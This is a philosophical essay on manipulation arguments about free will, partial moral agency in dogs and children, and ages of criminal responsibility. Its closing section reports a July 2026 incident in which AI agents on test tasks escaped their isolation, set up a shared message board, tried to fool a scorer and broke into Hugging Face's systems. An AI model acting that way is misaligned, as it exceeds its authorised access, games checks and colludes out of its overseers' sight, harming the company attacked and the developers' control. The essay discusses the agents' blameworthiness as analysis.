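2. Nothing that matters to responsibility distinguishes Ernie from an ordinary adult in a deterministic universe.
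3. So ordinary adults in a deterministic universe are not morally responsible for what they do.

*Incompatibilists* accept the conclusion and *compatibilists* reject it. According to the argument, if our universe is deterministic, an ordinary killer is in Ernie's position. He too began as a zygote that was bound, given everything around it, to become someone who would throw a rock. Blind causes produced his zygote, but he had no more control over them than Ernie had over Diana.

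Derk Pereboom, another philosopher of free will, tries to get from manipulation to ordinary life in smaller steps. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, and this leads him to the same decision.
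3. Plum grows up in an egoistic society that gives him the same tendencies.
4. Plum comes to have these tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, where nobody manipulates him.

Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. For example, Plum can respond to reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him. Pereboom then argues that no case differs from its neighbour in a way that matters. It seems irrelevant, for instance, whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the murder. So if Plum isn't responsible when the scientists press the button, he isn't responsible in the ordinary world either. Pereboom's explanation for all four cases is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

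### Whether Plum and Ernie act

If the neuroscientists had made Plum's arm swing, the killing would not have been his act. If they had produced each of his thoughts by pressing a button, it would be hard to identify anything that Plum himself did. Andrei Buckareff defends a view of this kind in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*.

The button in Pereboom's case does less than this. It changes how Plum reasons, and his own reasoning then leads him to act. Still, much depends on how we fill in the story. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, points out that Pereboom's four-case argument has more than one plausible interpretation, and concludes that the argument, not compatibilism, fails.

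It is much clearer that Ernie acts. Diana's plan works only because he deliberates. She chose this zygote because it would grow into someone who would judge it best to throw the rock, and if he had weighed his reasons differently, she would have needed a different zygote. Ernie also passes the test that the thermostat failed when an electrician wired the heater backwards, because he would do something else if throwing rocks had some other effect. So Diana's design is no reason to deny that Ernie acted, although it may be a reason not to blame him.

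### Hard-line replies

A compatibilist can insist that Ernie is responsible, which philosophers call a *hard-line* reply. Harry Frankfurt defended this reply by arguing that circumstances outside our control shape all of us, and that what counts is the sort of person someone is, however he became that way. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, admits that the opposite judgement is attractive but thinks compatibilists should resist it.

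Michael McKenna's main reply is to take Pereboom's cases in reverse order, starting with Plum in the ordinary deterministic world. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible there, so she should stay undecided. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, she should also be undecided about Plum after the scientists press the button.

The steps work equally well in both directions, but being undecided is a weak starting point. An engineer who doesn't know whether a bridge is safe should stop being undecided if she sees another of the same design collapse. Pereboom can say that the button is evidence of this kind, so McKenna needs a reason to distrust our judgement about it. He says that our intuitions developed alongside ordinary life and may be unreliable in situations so unlike it. He also points to ordinary people, such as some new parents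 and religious converts, whose values change radically without their foreseeing or controlling it. We don't normally excuse a convert's actions on the grounds that she didn't choose to be converted.

Perhaps our anger at Diana also distracts us from Ernie. We can check this by removing the manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, an exceptionally kind woman who sleeps through an electromagnetic storm and wakes up with the values of a murderer. She deliberates, decides to kill her neighbour and does so. Many people would hesitate to blame Natalie, even though there is nobody else to be angry with.

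But Natalie is not much like Ernie, because the storm destroyed the values she had, whereas Ernie's character is the only one he has ever had. Without Diana, Ernie is a man who grew from a zygote in the usual way, and most people would blame him. John Martin Fischer makes a similar point in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He supposes that an ordinary couple conceive Ernie, and argues that it makes no difference to Ernie's responsibility whether they intended him to do this particular thing thirty years later. This is persuasive, since Ernie could hardly excuse what he did by saying that his parents had hoped he would do it.

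Some hard-line replies concede a little more. McKenna has suggested that if someone else changes a person's values in mid-life, that person is fully responsible for what they then do, but responsible for fewer things than the rest of us, because they aren't responsible for the character they act from. Others think such people are to blame, but less than they would otherwise be.

### Soft-line replies

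A *soft-line* reply accepts that the manipulated person isn't responsible, but says he differs from ordinary people in some way that matters. Another of Mele's stories makes the best case for it. Chuck enjoys killing, and years ago he deliberately rid himself of his remaining scruples. Sally is one of the gentlest people on earth. One night, while she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and give her Chuck's. She wakes surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George, reflects on the desire, sees no good reason to resist it, and kills him that afternoon. Chuck and Sally now have much the same values, but many people would blame only Chuck.

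If they are right, responsibility depends partly on a person's history. One suggestion is that the psychologists *bypassed* Sally's capacity to judge her own values. This would explain why upbringing usually doesn't excuse people. A girl whose parents teach her to be selfish can notice what selfishness does to her friends and change her mind. Sally couldn't do this, because the psychologists removed everything she could have used to object.

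However, this doesn't help Ernie, who had no values or capacities for Diana to bypass. Fischer accepts the consequence. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis on whether machines could be moral agents, explains that Fischer excuses Plum when the scientists press the button but not when they program him at the start of his life. Fischer thinks that in the second case, the way Plum reasons is his own. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) likewise agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on history, but maintains that compatibilists can answer the zygote argument.

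Another argument, from Robyn Repko Waller, is that Ernie is less to blame because another agent intended him to do what he did and intervened to bring it about. This can't excuse Natalie, since storms have no intentions. De Marco and Cyr describe a general worry about soft-line replies, that a critic can probably invent a new victim for whatever condition the compatibilist proposes.

Stephen Kearns offers compatibilists a way to avoid choosing a condition. If Diana's manipulation removes Ernie's responsibility, then ordinary people differ from him, because nobody manipulated them. If it doesn't, then Diana is irrelevant, and incompatibilists should be able to describe an unmanipulated person who is obviously not responsible just because the universe is deterministic. This is a little too quick, because Diana might draw attention to something that was wrong all along, just as dye in a pipe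 can reveal a leak it didn't cause.

But Sally's case may draw attention to something other than determinism. De Marco and Cyr adapt a story of Mele's about Paru, who is as gentle as Sally until someone manipulates her in the same way. In Paru's universe not everything is determined, and until the last moment she might kill one of her neighbours, kill his twin, or pass out. She kills one of the twins, and she seems no more to blame than Sally. Mickelson argues that Ernie's problem is bad luck in his make-up, because he did not create himself in the way that freedom would require, and that deterministic laws are not the reason for this failure. If so, the trouble is that Ernie didn't set his own goals, not that a goddess set them. Nobody else chose the character they started with either, so a designed person is no worse off in this respect than anyone else.

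### Deserving to suffer

Pereboom also doubts that we would be responsible if the universe involved some chance. In *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), he concludes that nobody is blameworthy in the *basic desert* sense, in which a person deserves the pain of blame or punishment just because they knowingly did wrong, whether or not any good comes of it.

Pereboom thinks we may still detain dangerous people, much as we quarantine carriers of a disease who aren't at fault for having it. We may also tell wrongdoers what they did, ask them to acknowledge it, and try to get them to change. On this view, the hiker's brother could demand an explanation from Ernie and want him locked up, but it would be a mistake to want him to suffer on the grounds that he deserves it. Ernie is in one way a better target for these demands than the quarry company, since he can feel remorse.

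Diana's story seems to count more strongly against making Ernie suffer than against demanding an explanation from him. Once we know that she arranged everything, it's harder to see why his pain would be good in itself, but no harder to see why he should face up to what he did.

### Whether the act was wrong

None of these views implies that it was all right to throw the rock. Ernie did wrong on both a hard-line reply and a soft-line reply that excuses him, but on the soft-line reply he isn't to blame, much like someone who does wrong in excusable ignorance. The argument from guidance allows both answers, because Ernie could understand that the hiker's life was a reason to stop.

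An incompatibilist might object that Ernie couldn't have acted on that reason, since the past and the laws of nature ruled it out. If people ought to do only what they can do, it would be false that Ernie ought to have put the rock down. Pereboom takes this problem seriously, but he answers that we can still say that throwing the rock was bad, and still use "ought" to recommend doing otherwise to Ernie and to people like him. Such a recommendation does more than saying that a rock ought not to have fallen, because Ernie can take it into account next time.

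If nobody is ever blameworthy, Samuel Mason's definition of wrongness in terms of blame implies that nothing anyone does is wrong. Few people would accept this, even if they agreed with Pereboom about desert. So Mason's definition should rely on a kind of blame that doesn't involve deserving to suffer.

It also matters who does the blaming. Patrick Todd imagines that God designed the universe knowing that Ernie would kill, and argues that God would have no standing to blame him. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. But that explanation would rule out blame from anyone, and, as Matt King replies, there is something particularly wrong with blame from God. The man who planned a robbery can't lecture the robber about honesty, although the bank can. Similarly, Diana may have no right to complain about Ernie even though the hiker's family does.

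Ernie may himself have reason to resent Diana, since she used him to kill someone. David Alm argues that a manipulated person's reason to resent the manipulation is enough to show that he isn't responsible. That seems doubtful, because someone who has been wronged can still be responsible for wronging others. A gang leader wrongs the boy he trains to steal, but the boy may still wrong the people he steals from.

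### Experiments on blame

The zygote argument starts from an intuition about Ernie, so it helps to know what produces such intuitions. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, asked 78 American adults about industrial workers who raid a village during a food shortage, steal food and kill innocent people. About half the participants read that the workers' government had destroyed farm machinery and burned food stores on purpose, to provoke an attack. The rest read that it had done so by accident. The workers knew of no plot in either version.

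People agreed less strongly that the workers were to blame when the government had planned the attack than when the shortage was an accident, with average ratings of 4.35 and 5.32. In a later study with 300 people and four different stories, the averages were 4.20 and 5.15.

Another of their studies, with 334 people, kept the government's plot the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. Blame for the workers averaged 3.89 when they attacked the village the government had in mind and 4.27 when they attacked a different one. Blame for the government hardly changed (6.05 and 6.01), so people weren't just shifting blame between the workers and the government. Phillips and Shaw argue that when an agent does what someone else intended, people see that other person as having made the agent do it.

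The difference between the villages is small, but even a small difference is hard to justify, because the workers were just as hungry, killed just as deliberately, and didn't know which village the government preferred. If matching a hidden plan makes people look like puppets even when it changes nothing about them, then our reluctance to blame Ernie, whose act matches Diana's plan perfectly, is weaker evidence that he isn't to blame than it seems.

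Some effects of manipulation look more reasonable. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, gave 480 people variations on six stories. In one, a tourist drops a drug from the top of a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather kill someone than get scalded. On a seven-point scale that combined ratings of responsibility, free will, blame and causation, the killers averaged 3.52 when they had been manipulated and 5.74 when an animal or object had prompted them to kill.

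These stories differ in several ways at once, so Murray and Lombrozo ran further experiments to separate them. Two of the results are especially relevant:

| What changed in the story | Responsibility before the change | Responsibility after it |
|---|---|---|
| The manipulator intends the death instead of merely foreseeing it | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The manipulator bypasses the killer's own thinking instead of altering his surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

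Bypassing had a far larger effect than intention. The effect of intention is also less certain, because what seems to be the same condition scored 4.87 in one experiment and 5.42 in the other. If people respond mainly to bypassing, they should feel more sympathy for Sally than for Ernie, whose thinking nobody interrupted.

Murray and Lombrozo also report that Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases in 2013 and found that people's ratings of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly across all four. Pereboom can reply that the differences people see between the cases shouldn't matter. The result about the villages gives this reply some support, but the reply makes it harder for him to rely on what people say about the button.

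### Whether anyone can design a moral agent

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots could have every capacity a moral agent needs and still not be moral agents, because engineers gave them those capacities. Gudmunsen thinks this is nearly right. He defines design as intentionally making or modifying a material thing so that it has a function. An agent counts as designed only if its function explains much of what it does. A person whose genes were edited to resist cancer isn't designed in this sense, because resisting cancer explains very little of her behaviour.

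His own principle is that a person can't be responsible for an act if its *causal source* is another agent's action. The causal source, an idea he takes from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, is roughly the cause that the act depends on most reliably across different circumstances. Whether you go home or stay usually depends on what you decide, so your decision is normally the source. But Ernie's act depends even more reliably on Diana. If she had wanted the hiker to live, she would have built someone who left the rock alone. Ordinary parents don't have this control, because the shuffling of genes largely breaks the link between their decision to have a child and what the child later does.

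Gudmunsen thinks only other agents can undermine a person's responsibility. On his view, Natalie would be responsible for what she does after an electrical storm changes her values, but Sally, whose values psychologists changed, would not. This is hard to believe, since both went to bed gentle, woke up murderous and had no say in the change. Unlike Natalie, Sally has a grievance against the psychologists, but George's family might reasonably ask why that should make her any less responsible for what she did to him.

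Since natural forces don't threaten responsibility on this view, Gudmunsen concludes that the most promising way to make an artificial moral agent is to let one evolve. Choosing its desires at random from a list wouldn't be enough, because the designer would still have written the list. But responsibility seems more likely to depend on how closely the designer controls what the agent does, which comes in degrees, than on whether the agent evolved. Diana could start a line of creatures evolving a million years in advance, knowing that it would end in Ernie, and she would control his act as tightly as before. An engineer who builds a machine directly, on the other hand, may have little idea what it will end up wanting.

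Even if Gudmunsen is right, his argument doesn't show that a designed person isn't an agent. He says moral agents must be able to respond to moral reasons and must also be responsible, and he thinks artificial systems could in principle respond to them. On his account, a designed person lacks only the autonomy that responsibility requires. If a moral agent is instead any agent whose conduct can be right or wrong, Ernie may well be one. A passer-by who found him on the ledge could have tried to talk him out of it, which is why Diana had to make sure nobody came past.

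## Partial moral agency in dogs and children

A passer-by could call a dog off the ledge, and could probably get a four-year-old to put the rock down by offering him a biscuit. Neither would be much like talking Ernie out of throwing the rock. Still, the dog and the child have more in common with Ernie than the frost does, and many people would say that both are partly moral agents. What "partly" means here depends on which aspect of agency comes in degrees.

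### What "degrees of agency" could mean

The simplest idea is that agency is a single quantity, like weight, so any two systems either have the same amount or one has more than the other. Fulda's scale, with bacteria near the bottom and people near the top, seems to fit this idea.

A guide dog and a four-year-old are hard to rank on a single scale of agency. A trained guide dog waits at the kerb and refuses an order to cross if a car is coming. Few parents would trust a four-year-old to do either. But the child can explain why he hit his sister, make a promise, and ask whether the dog minds wearing a harness. Without a way to weigh self-control against understanding, neither can be said to have more agency overall. It may be better to think of agency as several abilities that vary independently, just as a weightlifter and a marathon runner are fit in different ways.

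Agency could also have thresholds. A child grows steadily taller, but one day he can reach the door handle and open the door. Similarly, the abilities behind agency might increase smoothly and still make a sudden difference to what someone can do or how we ought to treat them.

### Information-processing classes

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose thresholds of this kind. (The lead author is Brett Kagan, who works on living neurons in dishes, not the Shelly Kagan who wrote about how animals count.) They sort systems by how an incoming signal, *I*, produces a response, *R*:

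- **Class I:** *R*(*t*) = α(*t*)*I*(*t*) + ε(*t*). The system multiplies the signal by α and adds some random noise, ε. The multiplier may drift over time, but never because of the signal. The system has no memory. Simple reflexes belong here.
- **Class II:** *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + ε(*t*). A fixed rule, *T*, transforms the signal, and the response can depend on past signals too. One example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received.
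- **Class III:** *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + ε*ₜ*, and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ). After each response, the rule *T* itself changes, in a way that a further rule, *G*, determines. Networks of living neurons do this.

Suppose three devices receive nothing for a while and then the signal 10 twice in a row, with no noise. A Class I device that doubles its input responds with 20 and 20. A Class II device that adds the latest signal to the one before responds with 10 and 20. A Class III device that starts by doubling, but cuts its multiplier to 1.5 after any response above 15, responds with 20 and 15.

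Kagan and colleagues looked for these differences in simulations by plotting each system's response against its input. A thermostat gave two fixed levels of response. A memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, showing that its response depended on the recent past. A memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that slowly drifted, because its rule was changing. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be genuine agents, though being in Class III is not enough.

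The boundaries between the classes are less clear than the equations make them look. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but a bang-bang thermostat is one that switches fully on or fully off. The problem with MENACE also applies more generally, because if we count the current version of *T* as part of the system's state, only the fixed rule *G* is left. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. But their classes seem to depend on what an observer counts as the rule and what as the state.

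Even if someone could fix this, the highest threshold is too low to distinguish dogs and four-year-olds from adults, since all three are far above it. The self-adjusting memristor is in Class III, and so, presumably, is a bacterium that adjusts its sensitivity as it swims.

Kagan and colleagues say that moral status is generally thought to require consciousness, and suggest that only conscious agency would bring it. They do not claim that Class III processing gives a system moral status. A conscious agent can have preferences, interests or values that guide what it does, whereas a memristor adjusts its sensitivity without preferring anything. Finding Class III processing in a dish of neurons would therefore not show that anyone could wrong the dish.

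### Acting from concern

In *Good Dog?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Mark Rowlands describes a video of a dog hit by a car and left unconscious on a busy motorway in Chile. Another dog weaves through the traffic and drags it to the side of the road. Rowlands suggests that concern for its companion could have motivated the second dog. Concern for others is central to morality, so a dog that acts from it seems to act morally.

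Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, calls such an animal a *moral subject*, meaning that it is at least sometimes motivated by moral considerations. He reserves the term *moral agent* for beings that are responsible for what they do. But Gudmunsen notes that some philosophers don't think moral agents have to be responsible. If a moral agent is just an agent whose conduct can be right or wrong, many of Rowlands's moral subjects might qualify.

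Rowlands is arguing against a common line of thought:

1. A dog can't examine its own motives.
2. So it has no control over them.
3. So it isn't responsible for acting on them.
4. A morally good motive is one that we ought to act on, and "ought" implies "can", so only a responsible being can have moral motives.
5. So a dog can't act morally.

He objects to the second step because examining my motives gives me control over them only if I control the examination. If controlling the examination requires examining it too, the same problem comes up again. He objects to the fourth step because some uses of "ought" don't imply control. A smoker who can't stop still ought to stop if she wants a long life. In the same way, the dog ought to help its companion because helping is good, even if the dog couldn't have done anything else.

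The objection about control may also count against holding people responsible. If examining our motives doesn't give us control, people may have no more control than dogs, and Rowlands needs another reason to hold only people responsible. He does seem to want that distinction, since he says in IAI's *Animal Morality* that putting animals on trial is silly. The best reason seems to be that people understand what they are doing and why it matters.

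The other objection is stronger. It relies on something like Schroeder's evaluative "ought", as in "Larry ought to win the lottery". But the dog's case differs from Larry's. If Rowlands is right about the dog's motive, the danger to its companion both made the rescue good and moved the dog to attempt it.

Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, agrees that dogs act. *Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard 2004) points out that the smell of a pie can make you salivate or go to the kitchen, but only the second is an action, because you take it to be an appropriate response to the pie. Animals can do this too. A cat sees a mouse as something to chase, and a puppy that has met a porcupine learns to see porcupines as something to avoid. But the cat isn't thinking about its own wish to chase the mouse, whereas a person can notice what she is inclined to do, and why, and ask herself whether she should do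 it.

Korsgaard (2010) thinks morality depends on this ability, which she describes in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* as the capacity to do something because you think you ought to. She says this belongs to the form of moral motivation rather than its content. She could therefore accept that the dog felt real concern and still deny that it acted morally. She allows that animals differ from one another, and says in *Animal Selves and the Good* that an animal's self can be more or less unified. She also leaves open whether some other species might be rational.

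This seems too demanding as an account of acting well. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery when he asks himself whether he should. He concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, but finds that he can't. He acts from feeling for Jim and against his own judgment, and most readers think better of him for it.

Korsgaard's ability matters more for blame. If Huck had turned Jim in, we could have given him reasons to think his conscience was wrong, and he could have considered them. We can't reason this way with a dog that leaves its companion on the road. So it may be right to call a dog kind for rescuing its companion and wrong to blame one that runs away. The argument from guidance allows this, because it depends on whether an agent grasps a moral standard or the considerations behind it. A dog that sees that its companion is in danger may grasp one of those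 considerations without having any idea of a standard.

### Rats that free other rats

All this assumes that the dog was concerned, which a video can't show. Delon mentions another video, from Uganda, in which dominant male chimpanzees help females and young across a busy road, but the same doubt applies. We need experiments in which the animal has a choice and the researchers can vary what it gains by helping.

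Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, put a rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a small container. The free rat could open the door by butting it or leaning on it until it tipped over. According to Scientific American's *Rats Display Altruism*, 23 of 30 rats freed their cagemates. In the comparison groups, where the container was empty or held a toy rat, for instance, only 5 of 40 rats learned to open the door. When a second container held chocolate chips, the free rats opened both and typically shared the chocolate.

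A rat might instead open the door because it wants company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tried to rule this out by having the door release the trapped rat into a separate space, where the two couldn't touch. The free rats still opened it. But they had already learned to do so when it brought them company, so they may have continued out of habit, just as well-trained rats can keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

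In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues reversed the order, starting with a door that released the other rat into a separate space. Their rats did not learn to open it quickly until opening it brought contact. The desire for company is therefore a serious alternative to concern as an explanation. It explains the shared chocolate less well, since a rat could have eaten all the chips first and still had company.

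Another possibility is that rats treat another rat's distress as a warning of danger to themselves. Rowlands cites a 1959 study by Russell Church, in which rats pressed a lever for food less when doing so also gave another rat an electric shock. The effect was strongest in rats that had earlier been shocked at the same time as a neighbour. Those rats had learned to associate a neighbour's squeals with their own pain, so they may have been afraid for themselves.

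Peggy Mason said in a report on KACU, a public radio station, that the rats that never opened the door tended to freeze. She thinks they felt their partner's distress but couldn't calm down enough to help. If so, they may have been as concerned as the others and lacked only self-control, which is another reason to treat the two as separate abilities. Nobody would blame the seven rats that left a cagemate in the container.

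### When children start to judge by intention

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget describes telling children about two boys. One opens a door, not knowing there is a tray of cups behind it, and breaks fifteen cups. The other breaks one cup while climbing up to take some jam when his mother is out. Many younger children said the boy who broke fifteen cups was naughtier. Children who judged by the damage were about seven on average, and those who judged by the motive were about nine.

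Piaget's stories make it hard for children to judge by intention, because neither boy meant to break anything and a child has to ignore that one broke fourteen more cups than the other. Later researchers used simpler stories and found that children began to judge by intention at a younger age. Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2013) studied children between four and eight, and found that intention mattered more as children got older. It first affected whom they called naughty, and only later whom they wanted to punish.

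Part of the difficulty for young children is working out what other people know. Melanie Killen and colleagues (2011) told children about a child who throws away a paper bag while tidying up, not knowing that a classmate's cupcake is inside. Children who had trouble understanding false beliefs were more likely to think the child who threw away the bag meant harm.

The wording of the question also matters. When Gavin Nobes and colleagues (2016) repeated an earlier study with its original question, even adults judged mostly by the outcome, but intention counted for much more once the question was rephrased. For simple stories, the shift from outcome to intention seems to happen gradually between the ages of about four and eight, rather than at a single age.

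These studies test how children judge other people, not how well they can control themselves. An eight-year-old boy may know that hurting someone on purpose is worse than hurting them by accident, and still lose his temper and hit someone on purpose.

### Resentment and management

If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt. But as P. F. Strawson points out in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), you will normally resent the contempt in a way that you won't resent the accident. We care a great deal about what other people's actions show about their attitudes towards us.

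An excuse such as "He didn't realise" is a reason to stop resenting one injury, while an exemption such as "He's only a child" is a reason to see the person himself differently.

Strawson calls the alternative to resentment the *objective attitude*, in which we regard someone as a person to manage, treat or train. We can fight or even negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can't really quarrel or reason with him. A nurse may have to take this attitude toward a patient with severe delusions, and people sometimes take it toward a sane colleague because they are tired of arguing.

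Strawson thinks that anyone raising a young child has to combine managing the child with relating to them as one person to another. Children are becoming able to feel resentment and gratitude and to be proper targets of them, but they aren't yet fully capable of either. So parents gradually shift from management towards ordinary human relations.

Suppose a four-year-old boy hits his sister with a wooden spoon. His father puts the spoon on a high shelf, which would insult a seventeen-year-old but will prevent the next blow whether or not this boy understands anything. He also says, "That hurt her," and waits for an apology. The apology may not mean much today, but the boy will never learn what apologies are for if nobody asks him for one.

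People scold dogs too, and dogs often look guilty. Alexandra Horowitz tested this look in 2009 with 14 dogs, whose owners told them not to eat a treat and then left the room. Some owners came back believing that an innocent dog had eaten it. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat. Scolding can still train a dog, but the guilty look isn't evidence that the dog accepts the complaint. Unlike a toddler, a puppy isn't practicing to become a moral agent, so even if the two had the same abilities today, there would be a reason to start making moral demands of the toddler that doesn't apply to the puppy.

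### The age of criminal responsibility

Courts can't get to know a child as his father does, so legislators set a minimum age of criminal responsibility. It is ten in England and Wales, twelve in Scotland and fourteen in Germany. To hold someone aged fourteen to seventeen responsible, a German court must also find that he was mature enough to see that the act was wrong and to behave accordingly. German law thus treats understanding and self-control as separate requirements.

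Countries also differ in how they treat children above the age of criminal responsibility. According to the Howard League's *Punishing Children* (2016), most European countries treat a child's crime as a welfare matter and look for its causes, such as abuse or trouble at school, while England and Wales respond mainly with punishment. In Strawson's terms, most of Europe leans towards managing the child. Parents and victims can still be angry with the child under either approach.

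English judges also reduce the penalty for younger offenders. For a murder that would give an adult a starting point of 15 years in prison before any chance of release, rules that Parliament passed in 2022 set the starting point at 14 years if the offender was seventeen at the time, 10 years if fifteen or sixteen, and 8 years if fourteen or younger.

### The same act at four, ten and seventeen

Suppose a boy on the ledge throws a rock at the hiker, meaning to hit her, and kills her. He might be four, ten or seventeen. On a *scalar* view, the less capacity he has, the less he is to blame, however low his capacity. On a *threshold* view, he is not to blame at all if his capacity is below a certain level, and he has full standing and is fully to blame if it is above that level.

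In this example, the blame for an adult is 100, and the boy has a tenth of an adult's capacity at four, half at ten and nine tenths at seventeen. The threshold is four tenths of an adult's capacity. These numbers are invented, and they treat capacity as a single quantity, which we have seen reason to doubt.

| Age | Capacity | Blame on the scalar view | Blame on the threshold view | Starting point for an English judge |
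|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | No crime |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 8 years |
| 17 | 0.9 | 90 | 100 | 14 years |
| Adult | 1 | 100 | 100 | 15 years |

The scalar view does better with the ten-year-old, because it is hard to accept that a boy of ten is exactly as blameworthy as a man of thirty. Taliaferro (2011), asked about the same killing by a ten-year-old and a thirty-year-old, suggests that the child didn't grasp as fully how wrong it was. An article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, similarly argues that a murder can be just as terrible when a child commits it, even though the child's committing it is less terrible.

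But the scalar view goes wrong for anything with very little capacity. If a dog has a fiftieth of an adult's capacity, a dog that kills a child deserves a fiftieth of the blame an adult would. Most people think it deserves none. Rowlands says in The Philosophers' Magazine that people generally justify destroying such a dog on grounds of safety. The medieval courts that tried animals seem to have blamed something that can't be to blame at all, but on the scalar view their only mistake was being too severe.

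The view that blame should vary with capacity also has a problem with adults. Some adults are much more patient and perceptive than others, but we don't normally adjust blame to each adult's capacities. Defenders of a threshold can borrow an idea from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), that all points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though they lie at different distances from its centre. Perhaps everyone with enough capacity is likewise equally answerable, even if some people have much more than others.

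This is a good account of standing, but equal standing doesn't require equal blame. Standing determines whether we can fairly demand that someone justify what he did. How much we should blame him also depends on how hard it was for him to do better. If standing had a threshold and blame came in degrees above it, we would not blame the dog or the four-year-old, and we could still blame the ten-year-old less than an adult. The English rules have roughly this structure, though they set the threshold by age rather than ability.

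We would also need to ask which ability the child lacked. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged ten to thirty in 11 countries. Reasoning in calm conditions reached adult levels at about sixteen, but self-restraint kept developing after eighteen. A seventeen-year-old boy knows as well as an adult what a rock can do to someone's skull. His best case for leniency is that his friends were daring him and he didn't stop to think. That case is weak if he had planned the attack for a week. A ten-year-old boy may have planned it and still not have understood what the hiker and her family would lose.

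For the same reason, there may be no single age at which someone becomes answerable. A four-year-old boy can understand that hitting his sister with a spoon hurts her, so he could be a little to blame for it, and his father's complaint may be slightly more than practice for being held responsible. But he doesn't understand what a rock dropped from thirty metres would do to someone below, so he might not be to blame at all if he dropped one.

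Until 1998, English law required prosecutors to prove that a child between ten and thirteen knew the particular act was seriously wrong. A court could therefore convict a ten-year-old of throwing rocks at people and acquit the same boy of helping with a fraud that he hadn't understood.

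## Judging the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An English court once had to ask whether a ten-year-old knew that a particular act was seriously wrong, and we can ask something similar about these agents. Many of them wrote that the break-in was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but very few held back.

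In the computer industry, an *AI agent* is a language model that carries out a task by itself, writing out its reasoning and running commands on a computer, sometimes for days. Calling such a system an agent leaves open whether it acts in the philosophical sense.

### What happened in July 2026

METR, an organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to their instructions, agents would fail if they used any other method. But in an estimated 30 to 40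 per cent of the targets, the flaw couldn't be used to break in, so many agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them, and asked for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, divided up the work, and developed rules for pausing or vetoing a plan. One agent sent hundreds of assignments.

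The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flag without breaking into the target. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. On 11 July, after one agent had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents stopped running early the next day, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

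The agents were trying to beat a check that didn't exist. As METR understands it, they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Public criticism focused on OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI accepted that something had gone wrong on its side. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, it concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend) as of security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which sounds more like a diagnosis than an accusation.

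A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honour and remember it. Praising that agent doesn't commit the commenter to blaming the other 700, just as praising a kind dog doesn't commit us to blaming other dogs.

### Goals, adaptation and limits

METR's later evidence shows that many of the agents knew they were somewhere they shouldn't be. An early account in Fortune (2026) suggested that they hardly knew what they were doing, reporting that they had not explicitly set out to hack Hugging Face and may not even have thought of their work as cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may well have been right about that.

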